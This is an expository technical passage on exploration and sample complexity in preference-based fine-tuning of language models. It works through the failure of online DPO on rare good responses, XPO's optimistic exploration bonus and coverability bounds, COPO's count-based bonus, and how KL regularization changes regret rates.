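They then fine-tuned the last four layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for general chat. HyPO's length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the starting model. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, DPO reduced the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

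On the summarization task, HyPO's win rate was lower than published results for PPO. Song and colleagues say this may mean their theory misses some advantages of the two-stage method, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better. HyPO also cannot learn that an unfamiliar response is good, because its new samples carry no information about rewards.

### A good response that passive sampling does not find

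New labels do not necessarily solve that problem either. In May 2024, Xie and colleagues proved that online DPO can fail even though it obtains a fresh verdict on its own responses in every round. Their proposition holds for any β below log(2)/8, or about 0.087. For each such β there is a problem with one prompt and two responses in which, for every

T ≤ ½·exp(1/(8β)),

online DPO has a constant probability of producing only policies π_1, …, π_{T+1} that fall short of the optimal J_β by at least 1/8.

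In this problem, A has a reward of 1/2 and B has a reward of 1. The reference policy generates B with probability q = exp(−1/(8β)), and the policy class contains only π_ref and π*_β. Online DPO starts with π_1 = π_ref.

As long as the learner uses π_ref, both responses in a round are A with probability (1 − q)². A comparison of A with A, as before, does not distinguish the policies, so if the data contain nothing else, the two are tied and π_ref is a valid choice for the next round. The learner then samples from π_ref again, and the situation repeats. The probability that all T rounds compare A with A is therefore

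(1 − q)^(2T) ≥ (1 − q)^(1/q),

because T is at most 1/(2q). For the allowed values of β, the right-hand side is at least 0.31, and it approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as q becomes small.

It remains to show that π_ref is a poor policy. Always writing B earns a reward of 1 and has a KL divergence of log(1/q), so its penalty is β·log(1/q) = 1/8. The reference policy has no penalty and earns 1/2 + q/2 on average. Hence

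J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π_ref) ≥ (1 − 1/8) − (1/2 + q/2) = 3/8 − q/2,

and since q is less than 1/2, the gap is at least 1/8. This completes the proof.

The number of rounds depends very strongly on β:

| β | q, the reference probability of B | C*_ref | Rounds covered by the proposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.082 | 12.2 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.0019 | 518 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000037 | 268,000 | 134,000 |

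At β = 0.05, a common order of magnitude in practice, the proposition guarantees only six bad rounds, which is no obstacle. At β = 0.01, it guarantees about 134,000. In every row the number of bad rounds is about half of C*_ref, the largest density ratio between π*_β and π_ref. The learner is delayed because B is rare under π_ref. The exponential in 1/β comes from the choice of q. A smaller β makes it worthwhile to move to a rarer response, so the construction can make the good response rarer.

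The proof also relies on how the learner breaks ties. If it chose π*_β whenever the two policies fit the data equally well, it would generate B in the second round. Assuming that it stays with π_ref is more realistic, because training starts there and nothing in the data moves the learner away.

The same argument applies to iterative DPO and offline DPO. Xie and colleagues distinguish this failure from the advantage that Tang and colleagues measured for on-policy sampling. Sampling from the current policy corrects errors on responses the policy already generates, but here the policy almost never generates the response that matters.

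### Waiting for a pair against choosing one

The original two-response example, with rewards of 0 and 1, is harder than the proposition's problem at the same β of 0.05, because its reference policy produces B only once in a million responses. About two rounds in a million compare A with B, so a passive learner waits 500,000 rounds on average for its first informative pair and needs about 1.5 million rounds for a 95% chance of seeing one.

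The learner may still favor the wrong policy after its first informative comparison. Suppose the class again contains only π_ref and π*_β. If B wins that comparison, which happens 73.1% of the time, π*_β fits the data better and the learner switches to it immediately. If A wins, π_ref fits better, and the learner needs at least two more informative pairs before it switches, which takes another million rounds on average.

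A learner that compares A with B directly needs at most 29 comparisons for 95% confidence, by the same Hoeffding bound that gave 44 for 99%. The passive learner therefore spends almost all of its rounds waiting for B to appear.

This waiting always takes computation, but it uses up comparisons only if the learner sends uninformative pairs to the annotator. In the example, the learner could discard every pair of identical responses, so it would generate about a million responses but request only one label. However, a real language model rarely writes the same long response twice. If A stands for a million differently worded mediocre answers, the learner cannot tell in advance which pairs are uninformative, so it uses up labels as well as computation.

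The proposition applies only to online learners that explore passively. It does not rule out good guarantees when β is larger or π_ref covers the optimum better, and later work proved favorable bounds for passive sampling under other conditions. In the problem that Xie and colleagues constructed, a learner only has to prefer the untested policy when the data cannot distinguish between the two. Their algorithm, XPO, creates this preference by adding a term to the DPO loss.

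## Exploration bonuses and regret bounds in terms of coverability

XPO differs from online DPO in two ways. In round t, the learner draws one response, y_t, from its current policy π_t and the other, ỹ_t, from π_ref. After adding the verdict to its data, it chooses as its next policy the member of Π that minimizes

α·Σ_{i≤t} log π(ỹ_i) − Σ_{i≤t} log σ( β·log[π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)] − β·log[π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)] ),

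where y₊ and y₋ are the winner and loser of round i. The second sum, with its minus sign, is the usual DPO loss. The first sum is the exploration bonus of Xie and colleagues, and its weight α is a positive number that the designer sets. It lowers the loss of policies that give little probability to the responses π_ref has written. At the end, the learner returns whichever of its policies has the highest J_β, which it can estimate on validation data.

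### Why moving away from reference responses is optimistic

GOLF explores by picking the candidate reward function that promises the highest value among those that fit the data. XPO has no separate reward function, but each of its policies implies one. Suppose π is the optimal policy for a reward function r̂, so that π = π_ref·exp(r̂/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and averaging over the reference policy's responses gives

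−β·E_{π_ref}[log(π/π_ref)] = β·log Z − E_{π_ref}[r̂].

If r̂ were the true reward, β·log Z would be the highest achievable J_β, and E_{π_ref}[r̂] would be the J_β of the reference policy. The right-hand side is therefore the largest possible improvement in J_β over π_ref under r̂. Making reference responses less likely is the same as choosing a reward function under which this improvement is larger.

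In the two-response example with β = 0.05, let the class contain only π_ref and π*_β. The first round compares A with A, so the DPO loss is the same for both policies. π*_β assigns A a probability of 0.002 and a log-probability of −6.19, while the log-probability under π_ref is almost zero. XPO therefore selects π*_β for any positive α. In the second round, it almost certainly samples B and compares it with an A from π_ref.

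The bonus also helps in the unlucky case where A wins that comparison, which happens 26.9% of the time. The DPO loss of π*_β is then 0.62 higher than that of π_ref, so XPO returns to π_ref. Each later round adds another reference response and lowers the relative loss of π*_β by 6.19·α. With α = 0.0001, XPO tries B again after about 1,000 rounds. Online DPO would need several million more rounds on average to recover from the same result.

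A large α makes XPO explore too much. Suppose B is worth no more than A, and the class contains π_ref and a policy that would be optimal if B were worth 1. Each comparison of B with A then raises the second policy's loss by 0.12 on average. XPO still returns to B in a fraction of about 51·α of all rounds, which is 0.5% when α = 0.0001. When α = 0.02, the bonus always outweighs the evidence, and XPO never stops writing B.

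### Why one response comes from the reference policy

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so an optimistic learner needs a stable baseline for its new responses. Suppose π_ref generates A and B equally often, β = 0.02, and the learner wrongly believes that B is worth 1 and A is worth 0. Its policy then generates A with probability about 2 × 10⁻²². If both responses came from this policy, the learner would compare B with B in every round and never discover the mistake, even though π_ref covers both responses well. Xie and colleagues warn of this kind of failure when β is small. If one response came from π_ref instead, half of the comparisons would be between A and B.

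The theory allows the second response to come from any fixed policy, not just π_ref, and from some policies that change, such as an equal mixture of all the policies so far. The bonus then applies to responses from whichever policy is used.

The proof counts regret only for π_t, as is common in this literature, but a user who saw both responses would still receive a reference response in every round. Including the second response would add 0.309 per round in the two-response example with β = 0.05, so total regret would grow linearly with T.

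### The guarantee

The coefficient in the main theorem is trajectory-level coverability,

C_cov(Π) = min over μ of [ max over π in Π and τ of d^π(τ)/μ(τ) ].

Here τ is a whole trajectory, meaning a prompt with a complete response, and d^π(τ) is the probability that this prompt arrives and π answers it with this response. The theorem assumes that verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and two things about the policy class:

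- Realizability: π*_β belongs to Π.
- Bounded density ratios: |log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))| ≤ V_max/β for every policy in Π, every prompt and every response.

V_max limits the rewards that policies can imply. A designer can measure and control it, and if each policy is the optimal one for some reward function with values up to R_max, V_max is at most about R_max. For a suitable α, the returned policy π̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

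J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ O( (V_max + R_max)·e^(2·R_max)·√( C_cov(Π)·log(|Π|T/δ)·log²T / T ) ).

Leaving out logarithms of T and 1/δ, the learner comes within ε of the optimum after about

(V_max + R_max)²·e^(4·R_max)·C_cov(Π)·log|Π|/ε²

comparisons. The exponential factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model, and later algorithms remove it.

The right α is proportional to

β/((V_max + R_max)·e^(2·R_max)) · √( log(|Π|T/δ)/(T·C_cov(Π)) ).

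The theoretical choice of α requires knowing the number of rounds and the coverability in advance. Nobody knows the coverability of a real class of language models, so in practice α has to be tuned.

The guarantee is loose even in easy cases. The two-response example with β = 0.05 has R_max = 1, V_max = 0.69 and C_cov of about 2. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 31,000 comparisons, excluding logarithmic factors and unspecified constants, although 44 direct comparisons of A with B are enough to tell which is better with 99% confidence. Most of this excess comes from general-purpose constants and the 1/ε² rate, since coverability contributes only a factor of 2.

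### The preference version of the SEC

Xie and colleagues derive this theorem from a more general one, which contains a preference version of the SEC. For a policy π, define the error on a pair of responses as

e_π(y, y′) = β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − r(y) − ( β·log[π(y′)/π_ref(y′)] − r(y′) ).

This is the reward difference that π implies minus the true difference. The constants that depend only on the prompt cancel, so the error is zero for π*_β on every pair. The preference SEC is

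SEC_pref = max Σ_{t=1}^{T} (E_{π_t,π_ref}[e_{π_t}])² / max( V_max², Σ_{i<t} E_{π_i,π_ref}[e_{π_t}²] ),

where the first maximum is over all sequences of T policies in Π, and E_{π,π_ref} means that y comes from π and y′ from π_ref. Unlike the original SEC, it does not need a separate class of reward functions, because each policy supplies its own.

The preference SEC is at most O(C_cov(Π)·log T) when the second response comes from a fixed policy. For whole responses whose rewards are linear in d known features, with policies of the matching form, the SEC is of order d, up to logarithmic factors. XPO then needs about d²/ε² comparisons, ignoring the reward factors, however large C_cov is. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* gave an earlier guarantee with an equivalent coefficient, but its exploration step requires solving a complicated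 optimization problem.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from an exact formula for the shortfall of any policy π:

J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π) = β·E_{π_ref}[log π − log π*_β] + E_{π,π_ref}[e_π].

The derivation starts from the fact that r(y) − β·log(π*_β(y)/π_ref(y)) equals the optimal value for every response y. The average of this expression is therefore the same under any policy, so we can take it under π_ref. Subtracting J_β(π), then adding and subtracting β·E_{π_ref}[log π], gives the formula.

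The first term is positive when π promises too little improvement over π_ref and negative when it promises too much. The second term is the error in what π implies about its own responses. Two cases from the example with β = 0.05 show how they combine:

| True reward of B | Policy | First term | Second term | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | π_ref | 0.309 | 0 | 0.309 |
| 0 | The policy that would be optimal if B were worth 1 | −0.309 | 0.998 | 0.689 |

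In the first case, π_ref makes no error on its own responses, so only the bonus can expose the problem, and collecting more of those responses would not help. In the second case, the policy makes a large error on B, which it generates constantly, so comparisons quickly reveal the error.

The next step replaces the error on new responses with the error on past ones. Let S_t be the total squared error that π_t makes on the distributions of all earlier pairs. The definition of the preference SEC and the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means give, for any η > 0,

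Σ_t E_{π_t,π_ref}[e_{π_t}] ≤ SEC_pref/(2η) + (η/2)·Σ_t (V_max² + S_t).

Adding the first term of the shortfall formula leaves, for each round, the quantity

β·E_{π_ref}[log π_t − log π*_β] + (η/2)·S_t.

This quantity would be zero if π_t were π*_β. XPO's loss is a version of it that the learner can compute from samples. The bonus estimates the first part, and the DPO loss controls the second. XPO minimizes this loss over a class that contains π*_β, so the quantity cannot exceed zero by more than sampling error.

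Write L for log(|Π|T/δ) and κ for 1/(64·(V_max + R_max)²·e^(4·R_max)). Setting η to βκ/(αT) and summing over rounds, the average regret is at most a constant times

α·SEC_pref/(βκ) + β·L·log T/(α·T) + V_max·√(L/T).

The first term increases with α and the second decreases. The best α makes both equal to √(SEC_pref·L·log T/(κT)), which gives the theorem.

One of the two steps specific to preferences deals with pairs of responses. The potential argument compares the probability of the pair (y, y′) in round t with its average probability in earlier rounds. Because y′ always comes from π_ref, the probability of y′ cancels, leaving π_t(y) divided by the average of the earlier π_i(y). The bound therefore contains the coverability of single responses instead of pairs.

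The other step bounds the error in rewards, because regret depends on it and the DPO loss controls only the error in the predicted probability that one response beats the other. When one response is much better, a large error in rewards hardly changes this probability. For example, raising the reward gap from 5 to 6 moves the probability from 99.3% to 99.8%. Xie and colleagues bound the reward error by 8·(V_max + R_max)·e^(2·R_max) times the probability error, and κ comes from this multiplier.

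The proof also covers problems with several steps, provided that transitions after the starting state are deterministic. Token generation meets this condition, since the prompt and the tokens written so far determine the next state. With random transitions, the formula for the reward in terms of π*_β no longer holds for each trajectory, and Xie and colleagues do not consider the DPO loss suitable without further changes.

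### Coverability against coverage by the reference policy

The assumption on density ratios already implies that π_ref covers every policy in the class to within a factor of exp(V_max/β). A bound could use this number instead of C_cov. The two-response example, with the class containing only π_ref and π*_β, shows what this would cost:

| β | V_max | exp(V_max/β) | C_conc(π_ref) | C_cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
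| 0.2 | 1.00 | 148 | 148 | 1.0001 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 21,600 | 21,600 | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 998,000 | 998,000 | 2.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.72 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000,000 | 2.00 |

The last row differs because V_max also limits how little probability a policy can give to a response that is likely under π_ref. At β = 0.02, π*_β gives A almost no probability, so exp(V_max/β) is far larger than any density ratio that matters for coverage.

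C_cov is small here partly because the policy class is small. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 rare responses, each with a reference probability of one in a million, and that for each one the class contains the policy that would be optimal if that response had reward 1 and all others had reward 0. With β = 0.05, C_cov is then about 1,000, compared with a concentrability of 998,000 for π_ref. XPO may have to try every rare response, but it does not have to wait for them to be sampled from π_ref.

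Because the theorem has no factor of exp(1/β), the designer can also get a guarantee for reward alone by letting β shrink as the number of rounds grows. At β = 0.001, for example, the penalty for always writing B is only 0.014.

The conference version strengthens the comparison with online DPO. For any reference policy, Xie and colleagues construct a problem with K responses, where K can be as large as exp(1/(8β)) and β is below about 0.09. The response least likely under π_ref has a reward of 1, and the others have 0. The policy class again contains only π_ref and π*_β, so C_cov is at most 2. If online DPO stays with π_ref when the data cannot separate the two policies, it still has a constant probability of falling at least 1/8 short of π*_β in every round up to K/2. XPO's guarantee for the same problems does not get worse as K grows.

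### Fewer updates with larger batches

Updating a language model after every comparison is impractical. The conference version therefore analyzes a learner that collects K comparisons from each policy and makes T updates. The shortfall is then at most a constant times

V_max·C_cov(Π)/T + (V_max + R_max)·e^(2·R_max)·√( C_cov(Π)·log(|Π|T/δ)·log²T/(K·T) ).

About V_max·C_cov/ε updates are enough, which is of order 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The total number of comparisons still grows like C_cov/ε².

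Larger batches shrink only the second term, because even a large batch from one policy contains little information about responses that the policy does not generate. With the 1,000 rare responses, each optimistic policy samples essentially one of them, so the learner may need about 1,000 updates no matter how many comparisons it collects per update. Coverability therefore affects both how many updates and how much feedback the learner needs.

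### A simple loss that is hard to minimize

The theorem assumes that the learner finds the exact minimizer of the XPO loss. The loss is differentiable, so standard training software can handle it, but it is not convex, even for log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing constant. The DPO loss is convex for these policies, but the normalizing constant makes log π concave, so adding α·log π can make the total loss nonconvex.

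In the two-response example with β = 0.05, let g be the reward difference between B and A that a policy implies. Each reference response A contributes approximately

−α·log(1 + 0.000001·exp(g/β))

to the loss. This function is almost flat from g = 0 to about g = 0.6, and then it bends down to a slope of nearly −20·α. At g = 0, which is the reference policy, the slope is a million times smaller. Exact minimization over the two policies finds π*_β immediately, but gradient descent starting from π_ref barely moves, because comparisons of A with A add nothing to the slope. The saving in comparisons therefore depends on solving a search problem whose computational cost the theorem does not count.

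Xie and colleagues expect the minimization to become harder as β approaches zero. In that limit, a suitable choice of α turns the loss into the standard form of optimism, which is computationally intractable in general. When β is large compared with R_max, the loss is convex, but exploration is also less necessary.

### The 2024 experiment

The May 2024 version of the paper included a small test on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues ran three iterations with a large batch of comparisons in each, using a preference model as the judge. The baseline was iterative DPO with the same setup and no bonus. AlpacaEval 2 (with length control) and Arena-Hard test chat responses, and GSM8K tests school mathematics:

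| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| Iterative DPO, iteration 1 | 23.27 | 19.2 | 77.79 |
| Iterative DPO, iteration 2 | 23.68 | 20.1 | 72.10 |
| Iterative DPO, iteration 3 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, iteration 1 | 22.14 | 18.7 | 76.57 |
| XPO, iteration 2 | 24.65 | 23.2 | 75.51 |
| XPO, iteration 3 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |

XPO scored about two points higher on both chat benchmarks. Xie and colleagues caution that training runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points on these benchmarks, so the lead could be due to chance. XPO also scored three points higher on GSM8K, but slightly lower on four other reasoning benchmarks in the appendix. A model from an earlier project, trained from the same starting point with four times as many generated responses, scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard.

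The runs differed from the algorithm in the theorem. Both responses came from the current policy, and the bonus applied to those responses instead of fresh ones from π_ref. The weight α was 0.00001 in the first iteration, half that in the second and zero in the third, so the last update used the ordinary DPO loss. The code also clipped the log-ratio in the bonus at ±500, because the bonus itself does not stop probabilities from falling towards zero. The batch theorem gives only a weak guarantee for three updates, because C_cov is at least 1 and the first term of the bound is then at least V_max/3. The experiment, which the conference version omits, gives weak evidence that a bonus of this type is useful and hardly tests the dependence on coverability.

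### Other exploration bonuses

Two papers with similar bonuses appeared in the same week as XPO: *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO), by Cen, Mei and colleagues, and *Self-Exploring Language Models* (SELM), by Zhang, Yu and colleagues. Both treat the whole response as a single action. According to Xie and colleagues, exploration helped in both papers' experiments, but SELM has no guarantee on the number of comparisons. VPO has such a guarantee for rewards linear in known features, with a factor that grows exponentially as β shrinks.

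That factor matters because exploration should avoid exponential growth in 1/β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the density ratio between π*_β and π_ref is at most exp(1/β), which is about 485 million at β = 0.05. A bound with such a factor can therefore be as large as one that relies on the worst possible coverage by π_ref, even though the algorithm explores.

The same kind of term with the opposite sign produces pessimism. Much like supervised fine-tuning, it raises the probability of the chosen responses instead of lowering it. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) used such a term for offline learning in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*.

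A different approach is to count how often the learner has seen each response. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, start from a reward that is linear in d known features. Their learner adds to each policy's estimated value a bonus for features that the comparisons have rarely tested. They prove a regret bound of order

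(d/γ)·√T, with 1/γ = 2 + e^B + e^(−B),

up to logarithms, where B limits the length of the weight vector. The bound contains no coverability coefficient. The dimension d takes its place, and 1/γ again grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards.

If data about one response can't help predict anything about another, each prompt-response pair needs its own feature. With 100 prompts and 1,000 responses, the number of features d is 100,000, and the number of comparisons grows like d², or 10¹⁰. XPO's bound has C_cov·log|Π| instead. C_cov is at most the number of responses, 1,000, however many prompts there are, and log|Π| is roughly 100,000, so the product is at most about 10⁸. Both figures leave out ε, other logarithms and reward factors. With a few informative features, however, the bound of Bai and colleagues and the SEC version of XPO's bound both grow like d².

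In the case without shared features, the bonus of Bai and colleagues becomes the average over the policy's responses of

1/√(N(x,y) + λ),

where N(x,y) counts the earlier appearances of response y to prompt x, and λ is a positive constant. Their algorithm, COPO, adds this average to the DPO objective. With λ = 1, an untried response has a bonus of 1, and one that has appeared 99 times has a bonus of 0.1. XPO's bonus does not fade in this way. A policy keeps the same advantage per reference response however often the learner has tried it, and only the DPO loss can outweigh that advantage.

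Exact counts are of little use for long texts, which hardly ever repeat. COPO instead estimates counts with a small neural network that takes as input the language model's internal representation of a prompt and response. Each time a response appears, the algorithm assigns it a random list of +1s and −1s, and the network is trained to predict the list. For a response that has appeared m times, the best prediction is the average of its m lists, and each entry in that average has an expected square of 1/m. A smaller output therefore indicates that similar responses have appeared more often. The regret bound assumes linear rewards and an exact bonus, so it does not cover this network.

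Bai and colleagues tested COPO on Zephyr and Llama 3 models and reported better results than several online baselines on instruction-following and academic benchmarks. Those gains do not show that COPO can find a response its model almost never writes. COPO estimates its bonus from responses the current policy generates. In the two-response example, B's large bonus therefore has no effect on training until the policy writes B.

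## How KL regularization changes the price of coverage

XPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε², the same rate as a learner that maximizes reward without any penalty. Its proof uses the KL term to express rewards through policies, but doesn't use the fact that the term also reduces the loss caused by small reward errors. Several papers since late 2024 use this fact to get bounds with a faster rate, and coverage appears in a different place in those bounds.

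### Why small reward errors cost so little

Without a KL penalty, a slight error in the estimated rewards can put the wrong response first. The learner then moves all its probability to that response, and the loss can be as large as the error. With the penalty, overrating a response by e raises the logarithm of its probability by roughly e/β, so the policy moves only a little. Because the KL divergence is strongly convex, a small move away from the optimum π*_β causes a loss of about β times the square of the move. The loss is therefore roughly β·(e/β)², or e²/β.

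To derive this properly, fix a prompt and let e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y). Move gradually from the true reward to the estimate with r_s = r + s·e, where s runs from 0 to 1. Let π_s be the optimal policy for r_s and Z_s its normalizing constant, so π_0 is π*_β and π_1 is the learner's policy π̂. The shortfall of π_s is β·KL(π_s‖π*_β). Since log(π_s/π*_β) = s·e/β − log(Z_s/Z_0), this equals

L(s) = s·E_{π_s}[e] − β·log(Z_s/Z_0).

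The derivative of β·log Z_s is E_{π_s}[e], and the derivative of E_{π_s}[e] is Var_{π_s}(e)/β. When we differentiate L(s), the two terms in E_{π_s}[e] cancel and leave (s/β)·Var_{π_s}(e). Integrating gives

J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂) = (1/β)·∫₀¹ s·Var_{π_s}(e) ds ≤ (1/(2β))·max over s of E_{π_s}[e²].

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) use a mean-value argument in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* to reach the same bound, apart from the factor of 1/2. The variance appears because adding a constant to every reward changes nothing.

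Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under π_ref, but the reward model overrates one of them:

| Overrated by | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00125 | 0.0164 |
| 0.05 | 0.00031 | 0.0055 |
| 0.025 | 0.00008 | 0.0015 |

At β = 1, halving the error divides the loss by four. At β = 0.05, the first halving divides it by only three, because the loss isn't quadratic in the error until the error is small compared with β.

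If the data cover the policies π_s well, this bound gives the 1/ε rate known from offline learning. The learner needs about log|R|/(βε) samples instead of log|R|/ε², where R is the class of reward functions. This is fewer samples only when ε is below β. At β = 0.05, the learner needs one fifth as many samples for ε = 0.01 and no fewer for ε = 0.1.

No algorithm can do better in general. Zhao and colleagues proved that every algorithm needs at least on the order of

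min( log|R|/(βε), log|R|/ε² )

samples on some problem, both with numerical rewards and with comparisons. The coverage coefficient in their hard problems stays below a constant, so the factor of 1/β is not a cost of poor coverage.

The fast rate also depends on keeping β fixed. A designer who cares only about reward has to lower β until the penalty hardly matters. In the two-response example where π_ref writes the good response B once in a million, always writing B has a penalty of 13.8·β. Keeping this below ε requires β < ε/13.8. Then log|R|/(βε) is at least 13.8·log|R|/ε², so the rate is no faster than 1/ε².

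### Adding coverage instead of multiplying by it

The bound contains the error under policies between π*_β and π̂, and an offline learner has to control that error with data from π_ref. Zhao, Ji and colleagues' lower bound shows that this can multiply the number of samples by C*_ref. The two-stage algorithm in *Sharp Analysis* escapes the multiplication by collecting data twice:

1. Sample m responses from π_ref, fit a reward model r̂₀ and compute its optimal policy π̂₀.
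2. Sample n responses from π̂₀, fit a reward model to all m + n samples and return its optimal policy.

The version for comparisons works in the same way, with pairs of responses. Neither stage has a bonus for novelty.

Coverage enters through a coefficient D². Any two candidate reward functions give a ratio, which is their squared difference on the response where they differ most divided by their mean squared difference over prompts and responses from π_ref. D² is the largest such ratio. The definition also allows for shifts in reward that depend only on the prompt. In the two-response example, D² is one million because two candidates can disagree about B alone.

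With many prompts, D² can exceed the largest density ratio between any policy and π_ref, because its denominator also averages over prompts. Zhao and colleagues state that D² never exceeds this ratio, but that holds only for a single prompt. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely prompts with two equally likely responses each. No density ratio exceeds 2, yet if two candidates differ on only one response to one prompt, D² is at least 2,000. D² is therefore small only if what the learner finds out about one prompt carries over to others.

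The first stage does not have to find the optimum. It only has to make the error at most β on every response. The squared error on any response is at most D² times the mean squared error on the data, so this takes

m ≈ D²·log|R|/β²

samples, whatever the final accuracy ε. The final reward model also fits the first-stage data, so its error is at most β everywhere too. Any reward function between r and the final estimate then differs from r̂₀ by at most 2β. Its optimal policy has a density ratio to π̂₀ of at most e⁴, or about 55, since both the exponential and the normalizing constant can change by a factor of e².

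From then on, data from π̂₀ cover every policy in the quadratic bound up to this constant. The second stage needs

n ≈ log|R|/(βε)

samples, and D² does not appear. For comparisons, both m and n contain an extra factor that is exponential in the range of the rewards.

With β = 0.05 and D² = 1,000, the first stage takes 400,000·log|R| samples. For ε = 0.001, the second stage adds 20,000·log|R|, up to constants. If the second stage's count were multiplied by D², it would be 20 million·log|R|. In the two-response example, however, the first stage alone takes 400 million·log|R| samples. The second stage takes fewer than that unless ε is below 0.00000005, again up to constants, so at any realistic accuracy most of the samples are still needed for coverage.

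Zhao and colleagues could not prove the additive form under local coverage, which limits density ratios only for policies within a KL radius of π_ref. Their bound under that condition is about C·log|R|/(βε) samples, where C is the local coefficient, and they leave open whether the additive form is possible. In simulations with five actions, splitting the samples equally between the two stages gave a much smaller shortfall than sampling only from π_ref.

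### Logarithmic regret through optimism

An optimistic learner can do without D² altogether. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyze KL-UCB. After each round, this algorithm fits a reward function, adds a bonus for uncertainty to every response, and adopts the optimal regularized policy for the total. With rewards between 0 and 1, its regret satisfies

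Reg(T) ≤ O( (1/β)·d·log(|R|T/δ) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor d is a close relative of the eluder coefficient. If rewards are linear in ten features, d is of order 10·log T, even in the earlier example where C_cov is one million.

Optimism helps because it makes the sign of the error known. With high probability, the estimate including the bonus is at least the true reward, so e(y) ≥ 0 for every response. Moving from the true reward to the estimate then shifts probability towards responses with larger errors, so E_{π_s}[e²] increases with s. Its largest value in the quadratic bound is therefore at s = 1, the learner's own policy, from which it is about to collect data. Offline pessimism gives the error the opposite sign, so the largest value is at s = 0, the optimal policy for the true reward.

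The last step is to add up the squared errors over all rounds. If the error in round t is 1/√t, then over a million rounds the errors add up to about 2,000, but their squares add up to only about 14. Over T rounds, the sum of the errors grows like √T and the sum of their squares grows like log T. Since d usually contains a logarithm of T as well, the full bound typically grows like (log T)².

Zhao and colleagues proved this for numerical rewards and expect standard techniques to extend it to comparisons. For problems with H steps, they obtain a similar bound with an extra factor of H² and with d summed over the steps.

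The bound grows without limit as β shrinks, but regret does not. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* shows where the change occurs. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that with K responses to a single prompt, every algorithm has regret of at least order

(K/β)·log(β²T/K)

on some problem when β ≥ √(K/T). For smaller β, the lower bound is about √(KT), as it is without a penalty. A version of KL-UCB matches both up to logarithmic factors. For ten responses and a million rounds, leaving out constants:

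| β | Order of the lower bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 115 |
| 0.05 | 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 2,300 |
| Near zero | 3,200 |

The factor K in a regret bound can come from estimating rewards rather than from coverage. With rewards between 0 and 1, density ratios between optimal regularized policies and π_ref never exceed exp(1/β), so the coverability of all such policies is at most exp(1/β) too. At β = 1 this limit is about 2.7, however large K is. The regret still grows with K because the learner has to estimate K unrelated rewards. Other bounds capture this difficulty in a log|R| term.

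These guarantees assume that the class R contains the true reward function. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its optimistic algorithm enlarges its bonuses to account for ζ, the largest error of the best candidate in the class. The regret bound has an explicit term for ζ and reduces to the KL-UCB guarantee when ζ = 0, but the algorithm needs ζ as an input.

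The quadratic formula indicates how much regret such an error causes even with unlimited data. The variance of an error that never exceeds ζ is at most ζ², so the best candidate's policy loses at most ζ²/(2β) per round. For ζ = 0.05, this bound is 0.00125 at β = 1 and 0.025 at β = 0.05, so a smaller β makes the learner more sensitive to a flawed reward class.

### Good policies cover the optimum

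Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, found a direct link between a policy's shortfall and its coverage. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and R, and that every policy in the class has density ratios to π_ref between exp(−R/β) and exp(R/β). Then the chi-square coverage of π*_β by any such policy π satisfies

E_{π*_β}[π*_β/π] ≤ 1 + κ(e^(2R/β))·(J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π))/β,

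where κ(x) = (x−1)²/(x−1−log x), which is close to x when x is large.

To prove the bound, let w = π*_β/π. The coverage minus one is E_π[(w−1)²]. The shortfall divided by β is KL(π‖π*_β) = E_π[−log w], which equals E_π[w−1−log w] because E_π[w] = 1. The ratio of (w−1)² to w−1−log w is κ(w), which increases with w. The assumption on density ratios keeps w below e^(2R/β), so the coverage minus one is at most κ(e^(2R/β)) times the shortfall divided by β.

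Without regularization, a nearly optimal policy need not cover the optimal policy's responses. For example, if two responses have nearly equal rewards, a policy that always produces the worse one is nearly optimal but provides no data on the better one. The assumption on density ratios excludes such deterministic policies, and the designer can impose it before learning begins because the KL-regularized optimal policy π*_β satisfies it.

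The link's usefulness depends heavily on β. With R = 1, a shortfall below 0.11 guarantees a coverage of at most 2 when β = 1. When β = 0.05, the same guarantee requires a shortfall below 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. In the two-response example at β = 0.05, an even split between A and B falls short by 0.120 and has a coverage of 1.99. A policy that writes A only twice in a billion responses covers the optimum much less well, with a coverage of about 2,050, even though it falls short by just 0.0001.

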